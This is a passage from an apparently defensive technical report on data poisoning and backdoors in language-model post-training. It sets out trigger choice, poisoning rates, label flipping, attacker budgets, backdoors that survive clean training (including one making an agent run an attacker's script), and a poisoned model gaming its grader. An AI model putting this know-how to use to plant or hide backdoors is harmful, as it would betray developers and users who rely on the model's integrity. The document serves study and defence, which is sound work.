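Six other triggers, from a single dollar sign to a long made-up word, gave similar results. Targeting particular records instead of choosing them at random made little consistent difference. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, triggered accuracy was 49% when the most harmful conversations were poisoned and 54% when only conversations about murder were, so both attacks were less effective than random selection. At 3%, both were more effective, with accuracies of 29% and 30%, compared with 38% for random selection. Each figure comes from a single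 trained model, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

### Why PPO needed about 5%

The attack succeeds only if the backdoor carries over from the poisoned reward model to the language model trained with it. To test this, Rando and Tramèr used 7B reward models to train both sizes of language model with PPO. They gave each language model 224 test prompts, with and without the trigger, and scored the answers with a clean reward model after removing the trigger from the prompts. The backdoor appeared when the attacker controlled 5% of harmless-base, or about 2,100 pairs, and was stronger at 10%. At lower rates, the standard attack had little effect on the language model, even though the reward model had already learned the backdoor. The larger language model was no more resistant than the smaller one.

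The main obstacle is that the attacker can't supply answers during PPO. The language model itself has to write a harmful answer to a triggered prompt before the reward model can reward it. Suppose it does so for one triggered prompt in twenty, and that PPO makes one pass over the prompts with one answer to each. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, there are 212 triggered prompts and about 11 harmful answers to reward. At 5%, there are about 106 harmful answers. The KL penalty also makes the attack harder because it pulls the model back towards the reference model, which seldom writes such answers.

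Rando and Tramèr also suspect that RLHF withstands a small attack for the same reason it withstands careless labelling. The workers who first labelled the data often disagreed with Anthropic's researchers, yet training on their labels still produced a useful model. This is probably not the full explanation, because reward models trained on the same noisy labels learned the backdoor from 212 pairs.

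Rando and Tramèr then varied the attack on the 7B model at a poisoning rate of 3%, where the standard version had failed:

- Two passes of PPO instead of one made the attack succeed, though less strongly than a rate of 5% with one pass.
- Poisoning only the most harmful conversations about murder also succeeded, but the backdoor worked mainly on that subject.
- Training the model to be helpful as well as harmless made no difference. Rando and Tramèr had wondered whether a model trained only for harmlessness was simply learning to decline everything.

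They took the first result as a sign that the poisoning rate matters more than how many poisoned prompts the model trains on in total. But a second pass repeats the same prompts, so it can't show what effect the same number of new poisoned prompts would have had.

The attack also needs PPO to reuse the reward model's prompts and assumes that nobody checks the labels, both of which a developer can change. The answers in harmless-base came from Anthropic's models, not from the models under attack, so a real attacker who saw the target model's own answers might do better or worse. Training was fragile, and Rando and Tramèr had to tune it to avoid garbled output. Without the trigger, their finished models scored as harmless even at the highest poisoning rates, but at 10% some of the published sample replies are only dots. Such a reply gets a harmless safety score, but a user would see at once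 that something was wrong.

### Whether SFT alone can do the same

Rando and Tramèr also trained the 7B model on the poisoned data with SFT alone, at poisoning rates of 5% and 10%. The backdoor did not carry over to new prompts and topics, and they concluded that RLHF made the backdoor universal. One possible explanation is that SFT teaches the model to copy particular answers, while the reward model learns the general rule that harmful answers are better when the trigger is present, and PPO applies that rule to whatever the language model writes.

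Later work shows that SFT can produce a broad backdoor under other conditions. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which could already converse and refuse. Their data mixed ordinary instructions with two equally large sets of harmful questions, one without the trigger and paired with refusals, the other with the trigger and paired with full answers. After fine-tuning, the model complied with new harmful questions if they contained the trigger and refused them otherwise.

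The refusals may have helped the attack by making the trigger the only reliable difference between questions to refuse and questions to answer. The harmful answers were also more clearly harmful than those in harmless-base, where the chosen answer in a poisoned pair is only the worse of two replies from an older model. The earlier negative result therefore holds for Rando and Tramèr's data and models, and a developer shouldn't assume SFT is immune.

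### Why DPO is more direct

Under DPO, a backdoor doesn't have to pass from a reward model to the language model, as one poisoned pair shows. The prompt contains the trigger, the harmful answer is marked as chosen, and the harmless answer is marked as rejected. The gradient of the DPO loss for this pair is

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\;\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_r)-\hat r(x,y_c)\big)\;\big[\nabla\log\pi(y_c\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi(y_r\mid x)\big]$$

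where $\hat r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ acts as the answer's score. Training moves against this gradient. The part in square brackets therefore pushes up the probability of the harmful text, word by word, and pushes down the probability of the harmless text. It does this in the language model itself, and the model never has to come up with the harmful answer.

The factor $\sigma(\cdot)$ sets each pair's weight in the training update. If the model has already learned to favour harmless answers by a gap of 1.10, the factor is 0.25 for an honest pair that the model ranks correctly and 0.75 for a poisoned pair, whose label contradicts what the model has learned. The poisoned pair therefore gets three times the weight. Reward model training weights pairs in the same way, but its updates only change scores.

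Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, tested DPO on harmless-base with the same kind of poisoning. They report that DPO can be poisoned with 0.5% of the data, while PPO needs at least 4%. The 0.5% figure applies only to an attacker who first trains a model on the clean data and uses its scores to find the most influential pairs to flip. With random pairs, DPO needed about 4% to 5%, much like PPO. When Pathmanathan and colleagues poisoned a random 10% and ran both methods themselves, the results were similar.

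GPT-4 rated how harmful the answers to triggered prompts were, from 1 for a refusal to 5 for full compliance. These are the average ratings for Llama 2 7B:

| Poisoned share of harmless-base | Random pairs, 2 passes | Selected pairs, 2 passes | Random pairs, 5 passes | Selected pairs, 5 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.99 | 1.79 | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 1.99 | 2.09 | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 1.98 | 2.50 | 2.20 | 3.46 |
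| 4% | 2.45 | 4.18 | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 3.98 | 2.93 | 4.32 |

With 0.5% of selected pairs, the attack had almost no effect after two passes over the data and became clear only with more training. Mistral 7B showed the same pattern under a different measure, while Gemma 7B was already affected after two passes. A lower $\beta$, which lets the model move further from the reference model, also made the attack stronger.

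To select the most influential pairs, an attacker needs the whole dataset and a model close to the one the developer will train. The most influential pairs for Llama 2 had almost no overlap with those for Mistral or Gemma, and the top 0.5% for Mistral and Gemma overlapped by 22%. In Brindle's table, the uploader of the public dataset could select pairs this way, but a single annotator could not.

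Selecting the pairs with the largest difference in reward did not make attacks on PPO more effective. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that PPO's two stages of learning protect it from such targeted poisoning. These results suggest that DPO's direct training on preference pairs helps an attacker who can choose which records to poison more than one who poisons them at random.

Pathmanathan and colleagues also tested the explanation at the start of this section by flipping labels without adding a trigger, which made the attack far harder. Flipping a carefully chosen 25% of the pairs had about the same effect as flipping a random 50%. In the worked example, the overall preference disappears at the same two figures. If 75% of labels favour the harmless answer, an attacker must flip a third of those, or 25% of all pairs, to reach an even split. Random flips partly cancel out, so the attacker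 must flip 50%. The match is partly luck because the example is so crude, but both results show that clean records make an attack without a trigger much harder.

Training directly on preferences with DPO doesn't always make a model write the preferred kind of answer. In Wu and colleagues' experiment with negative remarks about AI, the model learned the planted preference but usually didn't act on it when answering new prompts. DPO's loss can fall even as the model becomes less likely to write the chosen answer, for example if training halves that answer's probability and divides the rejected answer's probability by a thousand.

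### Longer answers

An attacker may want something less conspicuous than harmful advice, such as longer answers. Many companies charge for a model's output by the *token*, a word or piece of a word, so longer answers cost their customers more. In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) tried to make a model's answers longer by flipping labels alone, which an annotator could do without writing any prompts or answers. Their method, RankPoison, takes pairs in which the longer answer lost, excludes those whose reversal would most disturb what the reward model learns about safety, and flips the remaining pairs with the largest difference in length.

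Researchers flipped 5% of the labels in a public safety dataset and trained LLaMA-7B with PPO. For comparison, they flipped the same number of labels at random among pairs in which the longer answer had lost.

| Training labels | Average answer, in tokens | Answers longer than the clean model's | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 63 | – | 7.4% |
| Random flips | 74 | 57.1% | 13.7% |
| RankPoison | 86 | 73.1% | 9.9% |

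This attack has no trigger, so clean records counteract it, but only weakly. The clean reward model preferred the longer answer in 42% of test pairs (log-odds of −0.34), and RankPoison raised that share to 50%. The poisoned reward model had only lost a slight preference for short answers, but PPO still turned this into answers that were 36% longer on average. A preference is much easier to shift when honest labels are almost evenly split than when they mostly agree.

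Wang and colleagues also made a backdoor version, triggered by questions beginning with "How". The poisoned model gave a longer answer than the clean one to 70% of such questions and to 54% of other prompts. The separation is poor, as one would expect when many honest pairs also contain questions with this opening. The attack also reduced how often the reward model picked the safer answer on "How" questions, from 71% to 60%. An auditor could have noticed this drop by breaking test results down by the form of the question. On other prompts, the language model's share of harmful answers rose from 8.5% to 14.3%.

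These attacks assumed access to the whole preference dataset. An annotator who saw only part of it would have fewer suitable pairs to choose from.

### Promoting a company or cause

In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried to make a model mention a chosen name favourably or unfavourably, whatever the user asked. They poisoned two datasets: the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, and Stanford Human Preferences, which draws its comparisons from Reddit votes. They used six names, including Coca Cola, Pfizer and Planned Parenthood, with both sentiments on each dataset, for a total of 24 cases. Unlike the attackers described so far, their attacker added new pairs. A language model wrote answers that closely resembled the original preferred ones but also mentioned the name. The added pairs equalled 4.6% of the original HH-RLHF pairs and 1% of the Reddit pairs.

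The poisoned reward models scored the planted answer above the originally preferred one in 80% to 95% of comparisons on average, depending on the dataset and sentiment. Clean reward models did so in 14% to 31% of comparisons on HH-RLHF but 62% to 67% on the Reddit data, so the attack explains only part of the poisoned models' rate on Reddit. Poisoning did not change accuracy on ordinary pairs.

Baumgärtner and colleagues then trained an 11-billion-parameter model, FLAN-T5 XXL, with *Best-of-N* instead of PPO. In each round, the model writes 32 answers per prompt, the reward model picks the best, and the model trains on the chosen answers. They counted an attack as successful if the wanted mentions increased over three rounds and finally appeared in at least 10% of the top-ranked answers. Eighteen of the 24 attacks succeeded. Favourable mentions of all six names on HH-RLHF, and of four of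 the six on the Reddit data, each appeared in at least 95% of those answers. Unfavourable mentions were harder to produce, and in five cases they stayed at about 3% or less.

The attack needed no trigger in the prompt because the name in the answer served much the same purpose. The clean data rarely compares an answer that praises Coca Cola with one that doesn't, so it does little to counteract the planted preference.

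The failed attacks point to the same obstacle that Rando and Tramèr met with PPO. A reward model can only reinforce what the language model already writes. The attack succeeded whenever the model, after SFT, mentioned the name with the wanted sentiment in more than 5.3% of its answers. Baumgärtner and colleagues infer that an attacker who can poison only the reward model's data would probably need a name that the clean model already mentions about that often.

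They also tested the opposite case, where only the SFT data is poisoned, by having a clean reward model rank the poisoned language models' answers. It rarely picked answers with the planted name until most of the candidates contained it. They therefore recommend taking the SFT data and the reward model's data from different sources, or at least using a trusted source for the reward model. The test was only a simulation, since they did not retrain the language model on the clean reward model's choices. In Brindle's case, the advice would mean not using the chosen answers from the 70,000 downloaded pairs for SFT if the same pairs train the reward model.

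## How much poisoned data it takes, and whether later training removes it

Brindle's annotator can alter 1,000 pairs, but most published experiments give the amount of poisoned data as a percentage. Multiplying that percentage by the size of the set it refers to makes the two comparable. For example, Rando and Tramèr's 5% of harmless-base, which has about 42,400 pairs, is about 2,100 pairs.

Poisoning rates are easy to misread because papers calculate them from different sets of data. In one experiment in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the rate is 0.5% of the 4,500 SFT examples that contain a refusal. That is about 22 records, or 0.09% of all 24,500 examples. *POISONBENCH* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) gives rates as shares of complete preference datasets, and *Backdoors in RLVR* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives them as shares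 of a collection of tasks with checkable answers. Studies of *pretraining*, the first long stage of training on general text, usually count tokens.

| Study | Published rate | Share of what | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr | 5% | Pairs in harmless-base | 2,100 pairs |
| Fu and colleagues | 3% | Pairs in HH-RLHF | 4,900 pairs |
| Sanderson and colleagues, SFT | 0.5% | Examples with a refusal | 22 examples |
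| Sanderson and colleagues, DPO | 1% | Pairs in harmless-base | 420 pairs |
| Guo and colleagues | 2% | Checkable tasks | 200 tasks |
| Souly and colleagues, largest model | 0.00016% | Pretraining tokens | 250 documents |
| *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* | 0.1% | Pretraining tokens | 500,000 documents |

A developer can read such a result as a share of the dataset or as a fixed number of pairs. For Brindle's 100,000 pairs, a 1% share is 1,000 pairs, while the number that made up 1% of harmless-base is about 420. Nobody has settled which measure matters for preference data, so the cautious choice is the smaller figure. The annotator can alter more than 420 pairs. A single user account, with 50, cannot, but nine accounts could. If Brindle trained only on its 20,000 bought pairs, the share would give the smaller figure, 200.

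### The same attack on 22 models

Fu and colleagues built PoisonBench to compare 22 language models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, under identical attacks. They kept the SFT data clean and trained with DPO. The trigger was an ordinary question, "What do you think?", at the end of the prompt. In four scenarios, the attacker tried to make the model mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration by having a language model rewrite the chosen answers in 3% of the HH-RLHF pairs to include the term. In the other four, the attacker swapped the two answers in 5% of the pairs in UltraFeedback, another public dataset, to make the model less helpful, less truthful, less honest or worse at following instructions.

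Fu and colleagues measured how much more often a poisoned model mentioned each planted name after the trigger than a clean model did. Averaged over the four names, the increase ranged from 0.7 percentage points for Yi-1.5-9b to 82 for Qwen-1.5-14b. It did not consistently rise or fall with model size. In the Qwen-2.5 family, the increase was 8 points at 0.5 billion parameters, 31 at 7 billion, 78 at 14 billion and 54 at 32 billion. For Llama 2, it fell from 67 points at 7 billion parameters to 12 at 13 billion. In the UltraFeedback attacks, however, each larger Qwen-2.5 model lost more quality than the one before. Helpfulness fell sharply in every model, while honesty hardly changed in most.

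Results also varied within a single model. After poisoning, Llama-3.1-8b mentioned Trump 47 points more often but immigration less than 1 point more often. The choice of trigger mattered even more. At the same 3% poisoning rate, Llama-3-8b mentioned Tesla 6 points more often when the trigger was the ordinary question and 97 points more often when it was the rare word "SUDO". This fits the "marigold" example, which also used a rare trigger. The 97-point increase also shows that planted preferences can carry over strongly under DPO, though they did not in Wu and colleagues' experiment. Replacing DPO with any of four related methods made only a modest difference.

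To see how the effect depends on the poisoning rate, Fu and colleagues varied it from 0.01% to 5% for three models and two names. They report a *log-linear* relationship, meaning that the logarithm of the frequency rises in a straight line with the rate. For Llama-3-8b and Tesla, the line is

$$\log f = 143.37\,r - 7.41$$

where $f$ is the share of triggered answers that mention Tesla and $r$ is the poisoning rate, written as a fraction. It gives these values:

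| Poisoning rate (share of HH-RLHF) | Answers mentioning Tesla |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.06% |
| 0.1% | 0.07% |
| 1% | 0.25% |
| 3% | 4.5% |
| 5% | 79% |

Fu and colleagues conclude that even a minimal amount of poison can substantially change a model. Their own formula suggests the opposite for this case, because it predicts almost no effect at low rates, after which each further percentage point multiplies the frequency by about four. But the formula is also too unreliable for choosing a safe rate. For Llama-3-8b and Trump, the fitted line gives an impossible frequency of almost 190% at a 3% rate. For Qwen-1.5-14b and Tesla, it gives about 6%, whereas the main experiment found an increase of 65 points.

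A backdoor can also respond to triggers that no training record contains. In another test, the poisoned prompts gave the current year as 2024 or 2025, and the clean prompts gave it as 2022 or 2023. Llama-3-8b's helpfulness score was about 63 for the clean years and 27 for the poisoned ones. It was 28 for 2026 and 32 for 2027, although neither year appeared in the training prompts. An auditor who counts the records containing one exact phrase may therefore underestimate how many records contribute to the backdoor.

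### Bounds on the attacker's budget

Two groups have studied the attacker's budget mathematically, using simplified models with fixed features. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, asked how many pairs an attacker must *add* to make the trained model behave almost exactly as the attacker wants on every prompt. Their attacker knows the whole dataset and can construct any pair. For RLHF with single prompts and answers, one of their results is

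$$\hat n \;\le\; \left\lceil \frac{\lambda\lVert\omega\rVert^2 + 2\,\bar n\,\lVert\omega\rVert}{0.28} \right\rceil$$

Here $\hat n$ is the smallest number of added pairs that achieves the goal, and $\bar n$ is the number of clean pairs. The vector $\omega$ holds the reward-model weights that the attacker wants, $\lVert\omega\rVert$ is its length, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the regularization penalty. If $\lVert\omega\rVert$ is 1 and the penalty is negligible, 100,000 clean pairs give a bound of about 700,000 added pairs.

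This is an upper bound, so 700,000 pairs would be enough, but the attacker might need far fewer. Yang and colleagues cite this work as showing that the attacker *needs* a number of pairs proportional to the original dataset, which is more than Nika and colleagues proved. Nika and colleagues' lower bound for DPO falls as the clean dataset grows, and they acknowledge that it becomes meaningless when the dataset is large.

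The attacker's goal also explains why the upper bound grows with the dataset. To change a model's behaviour on every prompt, the attacker has to counteract all the clean pairs that favour the old behaviour. Clean pairs counteract a backdoor far less, as in the "marigold" example. If the clean pairs already favour the attacker's goal, the attacker does not need to add any poisoned data.

Yang and colleagues studied an attacker who can only flip existing labels before DPO training. They proved that exact success requires at least

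$$|F| \;\ge\; \frac{\lVert g\rVert}{2\beta}$$

flips. $F$ is the set of flipped pairs, and $g$ is the gradient of the clean loss, calculated at the model the attacker wants. Its length measures how strongly the clean data would pull training away from that model. Each flip shifts the gradient by at most $2\beta$, so cancelling a gradient of length 100 with $\beta=0.1$ takes at least 500 flips. The loss adds up all the pairs, so $g$ grows with the number of clean pairs that contradict the attacker's goal. On subjects where the attacker wants normal behaviour, the clean pairs' contributions roughly cancel.

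Yang and colleagues point out that a smaller $\beta$ weakens each flip. However, lowering $\beta$ is not a reliable defence, because it also shrinks the clean pairs' part of $g$, and Pathmanathan and colleagues found that it made their attack stronger.

Finding the smallest set of label flips an attacker needs is computationally hard in general, and sometimes no set works because the dataset lacks suitable pairs. Yang and colleagues offer two approximate search methods and identify conditions under which no attack with a given number of flips can succeed. Those conditions require a known target and fixed features, so they can't guarantee that a real language model is safe from an unknown attacker.

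The two results are therefore compatible. Nika and colleagues give a number of additions sufficient to change the whole model, while Yang and colleagues give the number of flips necessary to reach a chosen target. In both, the number of changes depends on how much clean data contradicts the attacker's goal, and the dataset's total size matters only insofar as it affects that amount.

### A near-constant number of documents

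Souly and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested whether a pretraining attack depends on the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training data. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and gave the larger models proportionally more text. Each poisoned document contained a trigger followed by gibberish, and the attack succeeded if the trained model wrote gibberish after the trigger. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

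They found the same pattern in supervised fine-tuning. In an experiment on harmful questions, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack success rate for a given number of poisoned examples. Repeating the experiment with GPT-3.5-turbo gave similar results.

The figure of 250 may not apply to preference pairs. The extra clean SFT data consisted of ordinary instructions, and the number of clean refusals always equalled the number of poisoned answers, so the experiment didn't test the effect of a large surplus of clean refusals. Pretraining and SFT also train the model directly on the planted text, whereas PPO doesn't and DPO does so only through the gap between two answers.

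Gibberish is also an easy behaviour to plant. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* used many more documents to teach a model to run a particular command, and the attack was far weaker with 2,500 documents. The arrangement of the data may matter too. When Souly and colleagues packed many poisoned examples into the same training batches, the model needed more of these examples to learn the backdoor. They suspect that the backdoor depends partly on how many separate updates include poison.

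They also note that none of the earlier post-training studies they reviewed, including Rando and Tramèr's, measured how attack success changes with the mix of clean and poisoned data. A near-constant number of poisoned examples is plausible but untested for DPO, since clean pairs without the trigger had no effect in the unregularized "marigold" example.

### Poison at two stages

An attacker may be able to alter both the SFT examples and the preference pairs. Sanderson and colleagues tested this with Llama-3 8B and three Qwen3 models. At the SFT stage, they added a trigger phrase to some harmful requests and replaced the refusals with compliant answers. At the preference stage, they poisoned harmless-base as Rando and Tramèr had, with the same trigger phrase. They then checked by hand whether the trained models complied with harmful requests from a test set of 250.

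Poisoning 2% of the refusals, about 90 examples, gave an attack success rate above 90% immediately after SFT. DPO or PPO on clean data then reduced that rate almost to zero in all four models. The next table shows results for Qwen3 1.7B after both SFT and DPO.

| Poisoned share of SFT refusals | Poisoned share of DPO pairs | Approximate records altered | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | 0% | Up to 180 | 0% |
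| 0% | 1.5% | 640 | 92.8% |
| 0% | 2% | 850 | 100% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 450 | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 300 | 60.8% |

Sanderson and colleagues add the two percentages together and describe 0.5% plus 1% as the same budget as 1.5% in DPO alone, but the percentages refer to different datasets. The split attack altered about 30% fewer records than the DPO-only attack, so it did even better than the comparison suggests. They also call 2% plus 0.5% a larger budget that achieved less, although it altered only about 300 records instead of 450. Counting records isn't an exact comparison either, because a poisoned SFT example contains a complete harmful answer, while a poisoned pair only reverses a preference.

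With PPO, the attack needed poison at both stages. Poisoning 5% of the reward model's pairs had almost no effect by itself, and clean PPO removed the SFT backdoor. Poisoning 2% of the refusals and 5% of the pairs together produced a strong backdoor in the larger models, but Qwen3 1.7B was resistant even when 10% of the pairs were poisoned. Both stages are probably needed because the SFT poison makes the model write harmful answers to triggered prompts, which the poisoned reward model can then reward.

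Rando and Tramèr's attack worked with 5% of harmless-base poisoned, and they report that it succeeded even when the SFT data was clean. Sanderson and colleagues used newer models and trained them on thousands of refusals during SFT, after which a model would rarely write a harmful answer by itself. The 5% figure therefore depends on what the model has learned before PPO begins.

These results show that auditing one stage at a time can miss a backdoor. Suppose two auditors who both know the trigger check a company's data separately. One trains a model on the SFT examples, follows this with clean PPO, and finds no backdoor. The other starts from a clean SFT model, uses the supplied preference pairs for the reward model and PPO, and finds almost nothing. Both approve their data, but a model trained on the two datasets together can still have a strong backdoor.

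An auditor should therefore add up the records each party can alter across all stages, and test a model trained on the actual combination of datasets. This gives Brindle another reason not to use the downloaded pairs at both stages.

Two attackers who don't coordinate are less of a concern. When Sanderson and colleagues used a different trigger at each stage, the poison did not combine in this way. They poisoned 1% of the data at each stage and scored Llama-3 8B's answers to harmful requests with a clean reward model, where lower scores indicate more harm. The average score was 1.14 without a trigger, 0.44 with the SFT trigger and −5.23 with the DPO trigger. Using both triggers gave about the same scores as the DPO trigger alone. With PPO, neither trigger had much effect.

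Sanderson and colleagues conclude that clean preference training only deactivates an SFT backdoor. They cite the renewed rise in the backdoor's success rate when the preference data is poisoned with the same trigger. But the poisoned preference pairs also teach the backdoor directly, so the rise doesn't prove that the old backdoor has returned. In a more direct test, they ran clean DPO between poisoned SFT and PPO with a poisoned reward model. The clean DPO largely suppressed the backdoor, and PPO with the poisoned reward model did not restore it. A backdoor planted during DPO did survive into PPO when the reward model was also poisoned.

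### Whether a backdoor survives clean training

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024) was an early and influential demonstration that a backdoor can survive safety training. As Souly and colleagues describe it, the researchers fine-tuned one of Anthropic's Claude models to show two planted behaviours. Both persisted through standard post-training, particularly in larger models that reasoned in hidden text before answering. The researchers planted the backdoors themselves, so their work is evidence about persistence but not about how many records an outsider would have to alter.

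Evidence is mixed on whether backdoors planted during pretraining survive post-training. Souly and colleagues report that their own backdoors did not. They also cite earlier experiments in which backdoors that made the model output gibberish survived SFT and DPO, while those that made it comply with harmful requests mostly did not.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* provides a clear case of a backdoor surviving later training. The researchers trained Qwen3 models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% came from poisoned documents. They then turned the models into command-line agents with clean SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The planted behaviour was to run a script from the attacker's server. In the main experiment, the trigger was a file path containing a company's name, which could appear in a user's request without any action by the attacker.

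The success rate for the 4-billion-parameter model was 92.0% after SFT, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. At the end of training, the rate was 51.9% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 13.1% for the 0.6-billion-parameter model. These figures count a prompt as a success if the model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts, so they are not comparable with the rates from Sanderson and colleagues. If every attempt had the same chance of success, a rate of about 8% per attempt would be enough to produce 92.7%.

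A rare string of characters was a weaker trigger, with 10.5% success in the largest model. The researchers used this trigger to test lower poisoning rates, with one training run at each rate. The final success rate fell from 20.0% at the original poisoning rate to 0.8% at 0.01%, and was 1.4% at 0.0005%. Documents that described the planted rule as a fact gave 92.7% success with the file-path trigger, while sample conversations demonstrating it gave 3.2%. Poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks.

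These results may differ from those for the SFT backdoors that disappeared because of whether the later training covered the backdoored behaviour. Sanderson and colleagues trained models to comply with harmful requests, and clean training on harmless-base directly counters that behaviour. The safety pairs in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* also come from HH-RLHF, but chat answers about harmful requests do little to train a model out of running a command when it meets a certain file path. This explanation is an inference from experiments with different models and attacks. It implies that one backdoor's disappearance during DPO is weak evidence that DPO would remove another.

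Further clean training can make a backdoor harder to notice. Souly and colleagues planted one that made a partly trained model switch from English to German after a trigger. At first, similar-looking phrases sometimes caused the switch too. Continued clean training soon stopped this, while the response to the real trigger faded only slowly.

### When clean data strengthens a backdoor

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases in which adding clean data strengthened the effect of poisoned data instead of diluting it. In their main experiment, they told a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue number lists for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. After fine-tuning on 5,000 of these lists, the original model never answered ordinary questions in German. When they added 100,000 lists produced for other users without the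 German instruction, the model answered in German 72.0% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never if it didn't.

Longer training on the 5,000 poisoned lists had no such effect, and even with twenty times as many poisoned lists and no clean data, the rate of German answers was at most 4.0%. With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the rate was 58.7% when 30% of the lists were poisoned and zero when all were clean or all were poisoned.

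Clarke and colleagues explain this with a regression model, which the following example simplifies. Let $a$ be the influence that training assigns to the task, continuing a number list, and $b$ the influence it assigns to the name Michael. Poisoned examples always contain both, so they only establish that $a+b=1$. Regularization decides how to divide the total. Suppose it penalizes $b$ nine times as heavily as $a$, and each clean example adds a further penalty of $a^2$, because it has the task without the German influence. With $n$ clean examples, training minimizes

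$$(1+n)\,a^2 + 9\,b^2 \quad\text{with } a+b=1, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad b=\frac{1+n}{10+n}$$

$b$ is 0.1 without clean examples, 0.55 with 10 and 0.91 with 90. An ordinary question from Michael contains the name but not the task, so only $b$ affects the answer. The "marigold" example already had thousands of clean pairs to provide this contrast, so adding more made no difference.

The effect also appeared in experiments that did not use hidden signals in number lists. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on 600 old-fashioned bird names given to a user named Michael, and at most 10% of its answers to him on other subjects sounded like the nineteenth century. Adding 20,000 modern bird names given to other users raised the figure to 71.9%. In a third experiment, the poisoned examples showed a model following an instruction to game the test used to grade its work. Adding clean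 examples with a normal instruction raised the rate of harmful or hostile answers from 6.7% to 15.7% when the model was given the gaming instruction.

For a strong backdoor, the clean data had to resemble the poison in task and format but lack the trigger. Using unrelated instructions instead weakened the backdoor, and too few poisoned examples produced none. By contrast, *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) reports that replacing some of the answers under the triggering instruction with clean ones weakened the unwanted behaviour in every set-up. This matches the earlier example, in which honest prompts containing "marigold" weakened the attack. Adding clean data therefore helps against a backdoor when the data includes the trigger, which a developer usually doesn't know.

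All these experiments used example answers, so they provide little evidence of how many poisoned preference pairs an attack would need. They do expose a weakness in the common check of training a test model on a suspicious batch alone. An auditor who does this may see no effect, even if the same batch creates a backdoor in the full dataset. The test model should instead be trained on the batch together with the clean data the developer plans to use.

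### Training on checkable rewards

Sanderson and colleagues argue that group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is robust to preference poisoning by design. GRPO has the model write several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If a fixed rule provides the scores, this stage uses no preference labels, so an attacker has none to flip. GRPO can also use scores from a reward model, so the protection comes from the fixed rule rather than from GRPO itself.

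Guo and colleagues planted a backdoor during GRPO training without changing the rule that scored answers. They added 200 prompts to between 8,000 and 13,000 tasks in mathematics, science or programming. Each added prompt combined a checkable problem with a harmful request, and its instructions led the model to stop without solving the problem if it refused the request. The rule correctly rewarded solutions and gave no reward for refusals, but training reinforced the entire answer, including the harmful part.

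Both findings can be true because they concern different parts of a record. A fixed rule prevents attacks through the labels, but whoever supplies the prompts can still alter them. Someone who supplies math problems therefore belongs in the table of parties who can alter the data, even if every reference answer is correct.

For Llama-3-8B trained on mathematics, the attack succeeded 75.7% of the time, compared with 10.7% after the same training without the planted prompts. The model's mathematics score was almost the same either way. Across five models and three types of task, the success rate ranged from about 60% to 76%. It depended mainly on the number of planted prompts and changed little with the amount of clean data, as Souly and colleagues had found for SFT.

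Guo and colleagues also compared training methods on Qwen2.5-3B. SFT needed only about 50 poisoned examples to match the success of 200 planted prompts in GRPO, and RLHF was the hardest to poison. But the GRPO backdoor carried over better to harmful agent and programming tasks unlike those in training, where it succeeded 81.9% of the time, compared with 38.9% for SFT with 200 poisoned examples. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the trigger is a long set of instructions, which someone reading the prompts is much more likely to notice than a single odd word.

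## How private information enters preference data and gets out of the model

Users give Brindle's chatbot personal details even though it never asks for them. One customer might paste in an email to a plumber, with two names and a phone number, and ask for a politer version. If Brindle then asks the customer to pick between two rewrites, the preference pair records the customer's choice and can contain the phone number three times, once in the prompt and once in each rewrite.

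### What is private in a preference pair

Answers can be as sensitive as prompts. A translation, a summary or an edited email repeats most of what the user pasted in, and an expert who writes example answers may draw on an employer's internal knowledge. Masking the prompt during SFT doesn't protect private details that appear in the answer.

The label can be private too. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) describes the judgments of crowd workers and experts as encoding "personal values and cultural context". A preference for a politer email reveals little, but a choice between two answers about abortion may reveal a political view. One such label is weak evidence, since the person may have just liked the writing, but a hundred labels under the same worker number amount to a profile. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) treats only the label as secret. It assumes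 an attacker who knows the prompt and both answers and tries to work out which one the person chose.

### How often personal details appear

The most direct evidence comes from Chatbot Arena Conversations, a public dataset of 33,000 conversations in which users compared the answers of two models. Its publishers had tried to remove every conversation with personal information. In *Privacy-Preserving Instructions for Aligning Large Language Models*, Yu, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) screened 12,472 of the users' instructions with a language model, had people check the results, and still found at least a thousand sensitive pieces of text, including full names, email addresses and specific locations. They also point out that annotators read such instructions before training begins, so protecting only the finished model does not prevent this exposure.

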